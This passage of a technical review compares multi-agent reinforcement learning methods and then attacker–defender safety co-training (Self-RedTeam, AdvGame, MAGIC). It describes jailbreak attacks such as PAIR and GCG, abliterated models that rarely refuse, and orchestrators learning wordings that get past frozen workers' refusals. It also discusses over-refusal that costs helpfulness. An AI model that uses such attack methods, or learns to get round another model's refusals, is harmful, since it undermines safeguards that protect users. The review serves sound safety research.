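GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The search agent's steps get an advantage of +0.38 in the successful rollouts and −2.65 in the failed one. Sixteen of its 20 outputs come from the failed rollout, so its average advantage is −2.04.

This offset makes the search agent's updates larger and noisier, although in theory it cancels out over enough samples. Training cannot make all of an agent's possible outputs less likely at once, because their probabilities must add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update. But each update uses only a small sample. It pushes down hard on whichever outputs the agent happened to produce, and the direction of that push changes from batch to batch.

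### The inflation factor

The size of this effect follows from the formula for the advantage. Let *z* be the direction in which to change an agent's weights to make one of its outputs more likely. GRPO multiplies it by the advantage, so a step contributes:

*g* = (*R* − μ) ÷ σ × *z*

*R* is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. To measure how large an agent's updates are, take the average squared length of *g* over the agent's steps. If the length of *z* is unrelated to the reward, this average is a product:

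average of |*g*|² = average of |*z*|² × average of (*R* − μ)² ÷ σ²

Now let μₖ and σₖ² be the mean and variance of the reward over agent *k*'s own steps, and write *R* − μ as (*R* − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ). Squaring the sum gives three terms. The first averages σₖ² and the last is the constant (μₖ − μ)². The cross term averages zero, because *R* − μₖ does. What multiplies |*z*|² is therefore:

inflation factor = (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) ÷ σ²

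This matches the result in the paper. Feng and colleagues add a covariance term for cases where the length of *z* depends on the reward. They say this term is often much smaller than the main term, but report no measurements of it.

For the search agent, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the squared gap is (0.2 − 0.875)² = 0.456. The overall variance is 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109, so the search agent's factor is (0.16 + 0.456) ÷ 0.109, or about 5.6. The planning agent's factor is about 0.49. If *z* has a similar length for both, the search agent's average squared update is more than eleven times the planning agent's.

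Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with the agent's own μₖ and σₖ. The gap becomes zero and the variances cancel, so the factor is 1 for every agent. The search agent's advantages are now +2 for successful steps and −0.5 for failed ones, and they average zero across its steps.

The numbers depend on how rollout lengths vary, because the paper averages the overall reward over rollouts and each agent's reward over steps. In the example, all the rollouts are equally long, so both averages are 0.875. If the same 25 failed steps came from two shorter rollouts instead of one, six of the eight rollouts would succeed, so the baseline would fall to 0.75 and the search agent's factor would fall to about 2.5.

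Feng and colleagues also prove that an agent's gradient grows without limit if its inflation factor does, but the factor is bounded when the number of rollouts is fixed. No value in a set of *N* can lie more than √(*N* − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the factor is at most *N* − 1, which is 7 for a group of eight and 4 for the groups of five in their search experiments. A factor of 4 only doubles the typical length of an update, and the spikes in those experiments were far larger. A badly fitting baseline may start the instability, but something else must amplify it. For example, a noisy update might leave the model in a state where the next gradient is even larger.

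### What the new baseline improved

Feng and colleagues trained two small teams, one for mathematics and one for search. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If not, it calls a search agent, and if so, it calls an agent that writes the final answer. They trained each team both with shared weights and with separate models, using Qwen3 for mathematics and the older Qwen2.5 for search. The scores are accuracy averaged over 16 attempts at each question, then across six mathematics benchmarks or seven search benchmarks.

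| Task and model size | Single agent | Shared, GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Separate, GRPO | Separate, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better than GRPO in all eight comparisons. The paper reports relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, which equal 3.2 and 5.3 points. Most of the search gain comes from a single failed GRPO run with separate 7-billion-parameter models. In that run, the search agent's gradient norm (the length of its update before scaling) rose above 80 and then became "not a number", meaning the calculation had failed. The team of agents learned to stop calling the search agent. Without that run and its Dr. MAS counterpart, the average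 gain in search is 1.8 points, or about 5%.

The failed run is still the most useful evidence about instability because it shows what Moonshot may have wanted to avoid. Other GRPO runs, including those on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter models, had milder spikes, which were much smaller with Dr. MAS.

The researchers also applied each half of the remedy separately to the setup that had failed. Using each agent's own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9, and using both raised it to 43.8. In the worked example, the mean would help more, since using the search agent's own mean alone lowers its factor to 1.5, while using its own standard deviation alone lowers it only to 3.8. Feng and colleagues suggest that their agents' rewards differed more in spread than in average. Chance may also have affected the results, because the scores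 appear to come from single training runs.

Dr. MAS does not address Moonshot's other reason for freezing the workers, the difficulty of credit assignment, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. In the four suffrage attempts, the workers' own mean reward already equals the group's, so correct and wrong dates would both still have an average advantage of zero.

### Some agents take more optimizer steps than others

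*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, a May 2026 study, found that training could become unstable even when each agent had its own baseline, as agents do in Dr. MAS. The researchers trained three kinds of team.

| Workflow | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Eval-Opt | A generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back for revision |
| Voting | Three generators answer independently, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers |
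| Orch-Workers | An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a candidate solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer |

They trained each team on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with either shared or separate weights. They ran each of the 36 combinations once. To save memory, they left the base model unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. In the runs with separate weights, each kind of role had its own adapter, so the three voters shared one and the aggregator had another.

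In mathematics, the Voting and Orch-Workers teams with separate adapters improved and then got worse at the two larger sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter Orch-Workers team declined late, after step 290. The other three declines were larger:

| Team, separate adapters | Untrained | Best score | Last score by step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 54.9 |
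| Orch-Workers, 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 |

At 4 billion parameters, the Voting team lost almost all the accuracy it had gained. The loss came from the voters and workers, while the roles that made the final decision changed little.

The researchers trace the decline to how the trainer divides its data. In each round, the team attempts 64 problems eight times each, giving 512 rollouts. The trainer splits each adapter's outputs into mini-batches of 512 and takes one optimizer step, or weight update, per mini-batch. The aggregator writes one output per rollout, so its adapter takes one step per round. The three voters write 3 × 512 = 1,536 outputs, so their shared adapter takes three. The second and third steps also use text that the voters wrote before the first step changed their weights.

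More workers would worsen the imbalance. Under the same rule, if a team started 14 workers per task, as WideSeek-R1 did on average after training, a separate worker model would take about 14 steps for every step the orchestrator took.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Voting team again with all of the voters' outputs in one mini-batch. The team learned as fast as before, did not decline even in a longer run, and ended up performing better than a model trained alone. The researchers say only that the change delayed the decline, since it might have appeared later. The original trainer had also sorted the outputs by length before splitting them, so each of the three steps used outputs of a different length. Merging the steps removed that difference too, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered more.

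In another test, the researchers trained a single model on its own answers, with the same number of samples and steps as the voters, and its accuracy also peaked and then fell. So this kind of instability does not require agents that keep adapting to one another, the mechanism one might expect from Moonshot's argument. Having several workers leads to it indirectly, by increasing the number of outputs. This doesn't explain every case, because the Eval-Opt team with separate adapters also declined late at 1.7 billion parameters, and none of its roles had several instances.

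Developers can watch for the problem during training by tracking entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. At 1.7 billion parameters, the voters' entropy had risen to about 12 times its early level by the last measurement. Dr. MAS was unlikely to have this problem because its released code adjusts mini-batch sizes so that every model takes the same number of steps.

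### Where joint training pays

Training improved all 36 teams, but this does not show that the agents needed to learn together. The researchers also trained a single agent on the same problems and used that model in every role, without any training as a team. The table compares these teams with the jointly trained ones in mathematics, using the best checkpoint of each.

| Workflow | Weights | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
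|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt | Separate | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 |
| Eval-Opt | Shared | −3.3 | +2.1 | −6.1 |
| Voting | Separate | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
| Voting | Shared | −3.9 | −3.7 | −11.6 |
| Orch-Workers | Separate | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| Orch-Workers | Shared | −6.1 | −6.2 | −6.4 |

Only Eval-Opt with separate adapters was clearly better at every size. Orch-Workers, the workflow most like the systems in the earlier sections, was always worse. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 67.9 after joint training with separate adapters and 76.1 when the model trained alone filled every role. In programming, Eval-Opt with separate adapters again led at the two smaller sizes, but none of the jointly trained 4-billion-parameter teams beat using the model trained alone in every role.

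The workers themselves learned less in a team. In mathematics, the Orch-Workers workers' own answers were on average 12 points less accurate than those of a model trained alone. The reward may be part of the reason, because it depended only on the team's final answer, and 36% of the rewarded worker outputs were wrong. But when the researchers scored each voter on its own answer, the voters were still less accurate than the model trained alone, so better credit assignment did not solve the whole problem.

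Eval-Opt did better because its two roles learned a strategy together. Each response had a limit of 5,120 tokens. The evaluator learned to send back answers that hit the limit. The generator learned to finish a first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and to complete the others on a later turn. After training at 4 billion parameters, only 40% of first attempts were correct, but revision raised the team's accuracy to 75%. Before training, revision had added less than one percentage point.

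A longer response limit gives a single agent much of the same benefit without a team. With a limit of 15,360 tokens, the single agent scored 76.3 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 75.2 for Eval-Opt, and used less than half as many tokens. The team kept a clear lead only at the smallest size, 39.5 to 34.6.

Joint training had a much larger benefit on a planning task in *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which two agents were trained to find a path across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent writes and runs code, and the other checks the output and decides the moves. The pair solved 16% of the tasks when they were trained separately and then combined, and 96% when they were trained together. The coding agent learned to write standard search algorithms, and the other learned to interpret and correct the results.

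These findings are compatible. In the planning task and in Eval-Opt, each agent responds to the other's last action, so joint training can teach them things that separate training can't. By contrast, voters never see one another's answers, and the workers in Orch-Workers all attempt the same problem. A research system falls in between, because its workers usually search separately but the orchestrator can send a follow-up assignment after reading a weak report. M-GRPO works this way, and it also did better with a co-trained worker.

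### Shared or separate weights

Zhao and colleagues also compared shared and separate weights, using a method called AT-GRPO. GRPO assumes that the outputs it compares answer the same prompt. In a conversation between agents, this holds only at the start, because by the second turn each rollout has a different history. At every turn, AT-GRPO therefore samples four outputs from the same agent in the same situation, compares them, and continues from the best one. This requires a reward at every turn. In programming, for example, the agent that writes code is scored on the tests its program passes, and the agent that writes tests is scored on whether a known correct program passes them. Each agent's reward also includes a score for the team.

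Together with the results from Dr. MAS, this gives eight comparisons between separate and shared weights under a repaired version of GRPO:

| Source and task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, mathematics (4B, 8B) | +2.1 | −1.6 |
| Feng and colleagues, search (3B, 7B) | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, programming (1.7B, 8B) | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics (1.7B, 8B) | −2.1 | +3.9 |

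Each number is the advantage of separate weights in points, averaged over the paper's benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues give 3.05 points for programming with the smaller model, but that figure leaves out one of the three benchmarks. Separate weights have a slight advantage overall. The mathematics results trend in opposite directions as models grow, and two of the three mathematics benchmarks in Stronger-MAS have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth more than three points.

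Zhao and colleagues argue that whether agents share weights should depend on the task. Writing code and writing tests are different skills, so separate models can specialize. In mathematics, the agent that uses tools must also reason, so it can benefit from the other agent's training data. This explanation is plausible for their smaller model, but their larger model did better in mathematics with separate weights.

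The May 2026 study found a stronger advantage for separate weights. Runs with separate weights reached a higher best score in 16 of 18 matched pairs, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Their lead often shrank or reversed when their scores later fell.

The study also identified a technical reason why the shared runs learned slowly. The trainer averages the loss over the tokens in each output, so every output has the same total weight. If a voter writes 3,000 tokens and the aggregator writes 50, each of the aggregator's tokens counts 60 times as much. In mathematics, the deciding role's short outputs accounted for well over their proportional share of the weight changes, leaving the agents that solved the problems with less influence. Reweighting the loss by output length let the 1.7-billion-parameter Voting team reach 90% of the improvement common to both runs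 in 136 steps instead of 281. The faster run then declined, like the runs with separate weights. Comparisons of shared and separate weights can therefore depend on how the loss is weighted, which has little to do with specialization.

Training separate models need not take much more time or hardware than training one shared model. Feng and colleagues moved inactive models out of GPU memory, so three 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same eight GPUs as one, in about 26 hours instead of 25. In mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter models, training took 42 hours instead of 37. M-GRPO, by comparison, gave each model its own cluster. Separate models can also differ in size. When Feng and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering and kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy stayed almost the same and the estimated running cost fell by 42%.

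Specialization can also make trained agents hard to swap. When Zhao and colleagues gave each of their two planning agents the other's job, success fell from 96% to 6%. That test is harsher than replacing a worker with another model suited to the same job, so it doesn't rule out replacing co-trained workers.

### How far instability still justifies freezing

For models of up to about 8 billion parameters, instability is now a weak reason to freeze workers. Normalizing each agent's rewards separately and equalizing the number of optimizer steps both helped when researchers tried them, and each takes only a few lines of code. M-GRPO's two 30-billion-parameter models also trained together without collapsing.

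Kimi K2.5 is more than 100 times larger than the largest model tested with Dr. MAS or AT-GRPO, and its swarms are far larger than the teams in those tests. The Dr. MAS teams had two or three agents, and the search team stopped after four turns. Zhao and colleagues tested a team of seven on the AIME24 mathematics test, where AT-GRPO reached 47.7% and plain GRPO leveled off at 34.1%. But AT-GRPO teams of two scored 50% or more on the same test in their main experiments, so the seven-agent result is limited evidence that the method works well with larger teams.

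Training very large models may also be harder than these results suggest, because the worst failures in all three papers occurred above the smallest size tested. The Dr. MAS search team broke down with 7-billion-parameter models but not with 3-billion ones. In the May 2026 study, statistically significant declines occurred at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but not at 0.6 billion. In Stronger-MAS, training with plain GRPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter team's scores on all six programming and mathematics benchmarks, including a fall from 17.6 to 10.3 on CodeContests. With the smaller model, only one of the six scores fell, and by less than a point.

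Three papers with few repeated runs can't establish a trend, and Zhao and colleagues also used different programming data for their two model sizes. Still, the pattern makes it risky to assume that a fix tested on small models would work on a trillion-parameter model. Moonshot's caution was reasonable in February 2026, when Dr. MAS appeared, and nobody has since published a test at that scale showing it to be unnecessary.

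None of the three papers measures refusals. Feng and colleagues warn that more stable training could make powerful multi-agent systems easier to build and misuse, and they say Dr. MAS is not a safety mechanism by itself. Dr. MAS changes the size of an agent's updates but not which behaviour earns a reward, so the pressure against refusals remains. Workers that developers once froze to keep training stable may now come under that pressure.

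The Orch-Workers results suggest a better argument for freezing than instability. If a worker learns more by training alone, a developer could train it first, freeze it, and then train an orchestrator to direct it. None of these papers tested that arrangement. M-GRPO's frozen worker was trained only on simple questions, and the May 2026 study did not train an orchestrator to direct the model that had trained alone. A fair test would use the same total computation to compare that arrangement with a co-trained team that has separate baselines and equal numbers of optimizer steps.

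## Self-RedTeam and AdvGame: co-training for the sake of safety

The rewards for orchestrators and workers described so far measure task success and leave out safety. Other researchers train two roles together to make a model safer. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender learns to answer them safely. The researchers disagree, partly over safety, about whether the two roles should share weights.

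### One model in two opposing roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or only resembles a harmful one. The attacker rewrites the seed to make a harmful request harder to recognize or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender receives the rewritten prompt, but not the attacker's reasoning, and answers it. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, and whether the response was harmful or a refusal.

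The defender gets one score for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each score is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm score | Refusal score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | +2 |
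| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same total with the opposite sign, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. The harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Extra rewards encourage both roles to use the right format and encourage the attacker to keep the seed's original intent.

The attacker and defender get opposite rewards, so sharing a baseline skews training. Suppose the defender gets +2 in nine rounds and −2 in one. Its mean reward is +1.6 and the attacker's is −1.6, so the shared baseline is 0. Training would then reinforce nearly everything the defender wrote and discourage nearly everything the attacker wrote. Liu and colleagues normalize each role's advantages separately, much as Dr. MAS does for cooperating agents, and found this critical. They also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting checkpoint. MATPO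 and WideSeek-R1 have no such penalty.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues support their design with a theorem about an idealized version of the game. Each response receives a reward *r* from −1 to 1, with −1 for an unsafe response and 0 or more for a safe one. The defender tries to maximize the average of *r*, and the attacker tries to minimize it. According to the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

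The proof is short. Let *V* be the defender's average reward at equilibrium.

- The defender could switch to refusing everything, which never scores below 0. It has no reason to switch, so *V* ≥ 0.
- If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker has no reason to switch either, so *V* ≤ −1.

*V* can't be both, so no such prompt exists.

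The theorem defines a safe response as one that the reward model rates as safe, and the reward model can be wrong. The theorem also applies only at equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they do not guarantee that training reaches one.

The actual training objective also includes terms outside the zero-sum game, such as the format reward. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on each player's strategies and claim that the theorem still holds. But one of these limits bars the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender used in the proof. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, but it would then have to assume that the model can tell the two apart on every input, which is much of what training is supposed to achieve.

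Sharing weights creates another gap, because the theorem assumes each player can change its strategy while the other's stays the same, but an update to a shared model can change both. Training adds the two roles' gradients, which can cancel, so it could settle at a point where a defender with its own weights could still improve.

The results fall far short of the theorem's endpoint. By late in training, the defender's responses to its own attacker were almost always harmless, but the trained Qwen2.5-7B model still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded on 80% of the harmful behaviours tested, down from 88% before training.

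### Safety gains and their cost

The gains are substantial even short of that endpoint. Liu and colleagues trained four ordinary chat models and an "abliterated" Llama, a version altered so that it rarely refuses requests. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, combined here with known attack methods. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The table shows percentages before and after training.

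| Model | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
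| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The Qwen models kept their AlpacaEval scores only because Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training. Without those conversations, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Even with them, all four ordinary models lost 6 to 9 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as length limits.

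Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts, without an attacker. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful responses to 50.5% of WildJailbreak prompts after training on the fixed set and 37.2% after Self-RedTeam. For the 7B model, the rates were 56.6% and 48.9%, but on HarmBench the two methods tied at about 16%. The seed prompts for training came from WildJailbreak, so the advantage may be largest where the test resembles the training data. Self-RedTeam also trains on 50% more samples, because it adds the attacker's rewritten prompts to the originals.

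When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts came to rely on a single tactic. When the defender kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Against a fixed defender, the attacker has no need to look for another method once one works. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, found that co-training tended to make the attacks less diverse.

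### AdvGame's objection to sharing

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to giving the attacker and defender the same weights. Their method, AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025, trains two separate models. They argue that sharing weights entangles the two roles' aims, lets updates for one role affect the other, and can lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. They also argue that any model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

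Liu and colleagues did see attackers refuse. They sampled thousands of attack attempts from each model and counted the refusals:

| Model playing the attacker | Refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5, three sizes | 0.04% to 0.11% |

The paper attributes the attacker's refusals to Llama's known tendency to refuse too often. The Qwen results support this, since sharing weights did not lead to refusals there. The abliterated model is harder to explain this way, because it responded safely to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark before training and to 84.6% afterwards. Some of the refusals it learned as a defender may have carried over to its attacking role, but this is a guess without a measurement of the attacker's refusals before training.

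Separate weights alone don't solve the problem. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks even as a separate attacker, so they used an abliterated Llama instead. Starting the attacker from a different model solved the problem, but this requires separate weights.

Liu and colleagues defend using one model as both attacker and defender partly because it keeps safety training affordable for small research groups. A second model would double the memory needed or require moving weights in and out of GPU memory. They also argue that a model that attacks itself finds its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside opponent. Finally, they regard the attacker only as a means of training the defender, and the Llama defender became safer even though its attacker sometimes refused.

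The objection about deployment is harder to answer. With separate models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private, but a shared model contains both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the shared model's attacking role needs extra safeguards, and suggest system prompts that forbid the attack instructions, classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs, and controlled access to the weights. The benchmarks test the model only as a defender, so they don't measure how easily a user could get it to act as the attacker.

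### Separate models with swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues also object to the zero-sum reward. An attacker that is rewarded whenever the defender does badly can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. A defender trained against such an attacker learns little about harmful requests. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a more specific goal for each kind of seed.

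| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response that avoids the harmful request | A response that complies with it |
| Harmless | A response that complies | A response that avoids the request |

Gibberish now helps neither side. The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a seed and the defender gives two responses to each. A judge model compares the results in pairs and picks a winner. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models compare two responses more reliably than they score one. They then update both models with DPO, the preference method that MOAT uses for its orchestrator. To keep training stable, they generate the prompts and responses from a moving average of each model's recent weights.

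DPO compares each model with a fixed reference copy. If the defender could set every probability freely, its best strategy would be:

probability of a response = reference model's probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ a normalizing constant

AdvGame sets β, the strength of the pull towards the reference model, to 0.1. If a harmful response has a reward 1 point lower than a refusal, its probability relative to the refusal falls by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. That probability never reaches zero, so even at equilibrium the defender could still give a harmful response. The same is true of Self-RedTeam's defender, because its training also includes a KL penalty.

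Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The PAIR attack repeatedly revises a readable prompt based on the target's responses, and the GCG attack searches for token strings that are often unreadable. All figures are percentages. Lower is better except in the last row, which shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Test | Qwen | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
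|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, its intended target, and about as safe against GCG. General ability held up well. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama's from 33.6 to 41.0. But the Llama defender stopped answering almost a third of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, a large loss of helpfulness.

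### How much separate weights contributed

AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, its update method and its computing budget. AdvGame's training could use 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. Self-RedTeam's runs took about two to four hours on four H200s, or at most 16 GPU-hours.

Paulus and colleagues changed parts of their method one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak |
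|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 |
| GRPO with numerical scores | 14.9 | 22.3 |

The pairwise judge and the moving average made more difference than training the attacker. AdvGame's GRPO version is closest to Self-RedTeam, but it keeps the separate models and swapped rewards. It improved on Self-RedTeam by only about 2 points on HarmBench, though by 19 on WildJailbreak. Even the larger gain can't be attributed to separate weights alone, because the reward and the judge also changed. Isolating the effect of separate weights would require training AdvGame with shared weights, which none of these experiments did.

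### MAGIC: training in turns

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains a separate attacker and defender, but updates them in turns, starting with the defender and freezing each model while the other learns. Before this begins, the attacker learns to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary model would often refuse to write attacks.

Wen and colleagues also strengthen the equilibrium theorem. A Nash equilibrium does not directly constrain the defender's responses to prompts the attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt X, for which the defender's best possible reward is 0. If it sent prompt Y instead, half the defender's responses would be safe and useful, earning +1, and half would be harmful, earning −1. The average is still 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to Y, and the defender gains nothing by improving its responses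 to Y because the attacker never sends it. This is an equilibrium even though half the responses to Y are harmful. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, while language models usually sample from several.

MAGIC's theorem instead uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those that never arise. If a refusal always scores at least 0, every response the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe. But this equilibrium is harder to reach, and Wen and colleagues call it generally intractable to compute for language models, so they approximate it with alternating training.

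With Qwen2.5-7B, harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. X-Teaming still succeeded against MAGIC on 85.4% of its harmful seeds. MAGIC also includes a direct comparison of frozen and trained attackers:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
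| Defender, against a frozen attacker | 12.7 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Both, in turns | 19.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The defender trained against the frozen attacker gave fewer harmful responses, but it also refused more harmless requests and wrote less useful answers. In AdvGame, training the attacker reduced harmful responses without that trade-off. So training the attacker seems to help, but not always by making the defender harder to attack.

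Wen and colleagues justify separate weights by claiming that opposing objectives inevitably produce conflicting gradients in a shared model. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) tries to measure this conflict in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the cosine similarity between the two roles' gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions and 0 when they are unrelated. On malicious prompts, one comparison gave −0.005, with a z-score of −1.04, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. The paper still presents this as evidence of conflict. Its method gives each role a separate adapter on a common base model, which uses less memory than two full models.

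Some researchers consider the opposing pull useful. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one model in both roles, and describes the tension as a way to make the model balance creative attacks with safe responses. The published evidence doesn't show which side is right. The strongest arguments for separate weights are practical: a developer can start the attacker from a different model and never release it.

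### Why the gains do not carry over to task rewards

Whether the weights are shared or separate, these methods can make a defender safer because they reward it for handling harmful requests well. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request four times, refusing twice and complying twice. With the scores in Self-RedTeam's table, the rewards are +2, +2, −2 and −2, and GRPO would give each refusal an advantage of +1 and each harmful answer −1. A reward for completing the task would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, which would reverse the signs of the advantages.

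The game also needs players with conflicting rewards. The attacker earns reward when its attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward when it resists. In a cooperative system trained on task success, the orchestrator and the workers all earn reward when the subtask gets done, so no role is rewarded for resisting another, even if the workers are trained together with the orchestrator.

Sharing weights would not help either. In Self-RedTeam, refusals that the model learned as a defender may have carried over to its attacker role, but in MATPO and WideSeek-R1 neither role earns a reward for refusing.

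Like the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender, an orchestrator trained over frozen workers learns wordings that get results from a model that cannot adapt. The attacker's success rate stayed high throughout training, which shows that a frozen model's refusals offer limited protection against a partner trained to get around them. The comparison is limited because the attacker started from harmful requests and was rewarded for harm, while an orchestrator is not rewarded for harm itself and may see few harmful requests in training.

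A developer could add a safety reward to a cooperative system by mixing harmful requests and harmless lookalikes into the training tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026), a partial precedent, trains an attacker against several defender models at once and rewards the defenders both for resisting the attack and for completing their original tasks. A worker that reads web pages could be trained the same way, since it has to ignore malicious text and still finish its assignment.

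However, the judge would need the user's whole request. If it were given only one harmless-looking part of a harmful request, it would label that part harmless, and Self-RedTeam's scoring would give the worker +2 for helping and 0 for refusing.

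## Search agents trained by reinforcement learning: what happens to refusals

Nobody has published refusal tests for the co-trained workers in MATPO, WideSeek-R1 or M-GRPO. The closest evidence comes from single search agents, which do much the same job as a worker. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to search and then gave them harmful requests. The trained models still refused about as firmly as before, but some also sent harmful queries to the search engine.

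### Refusals before and after training

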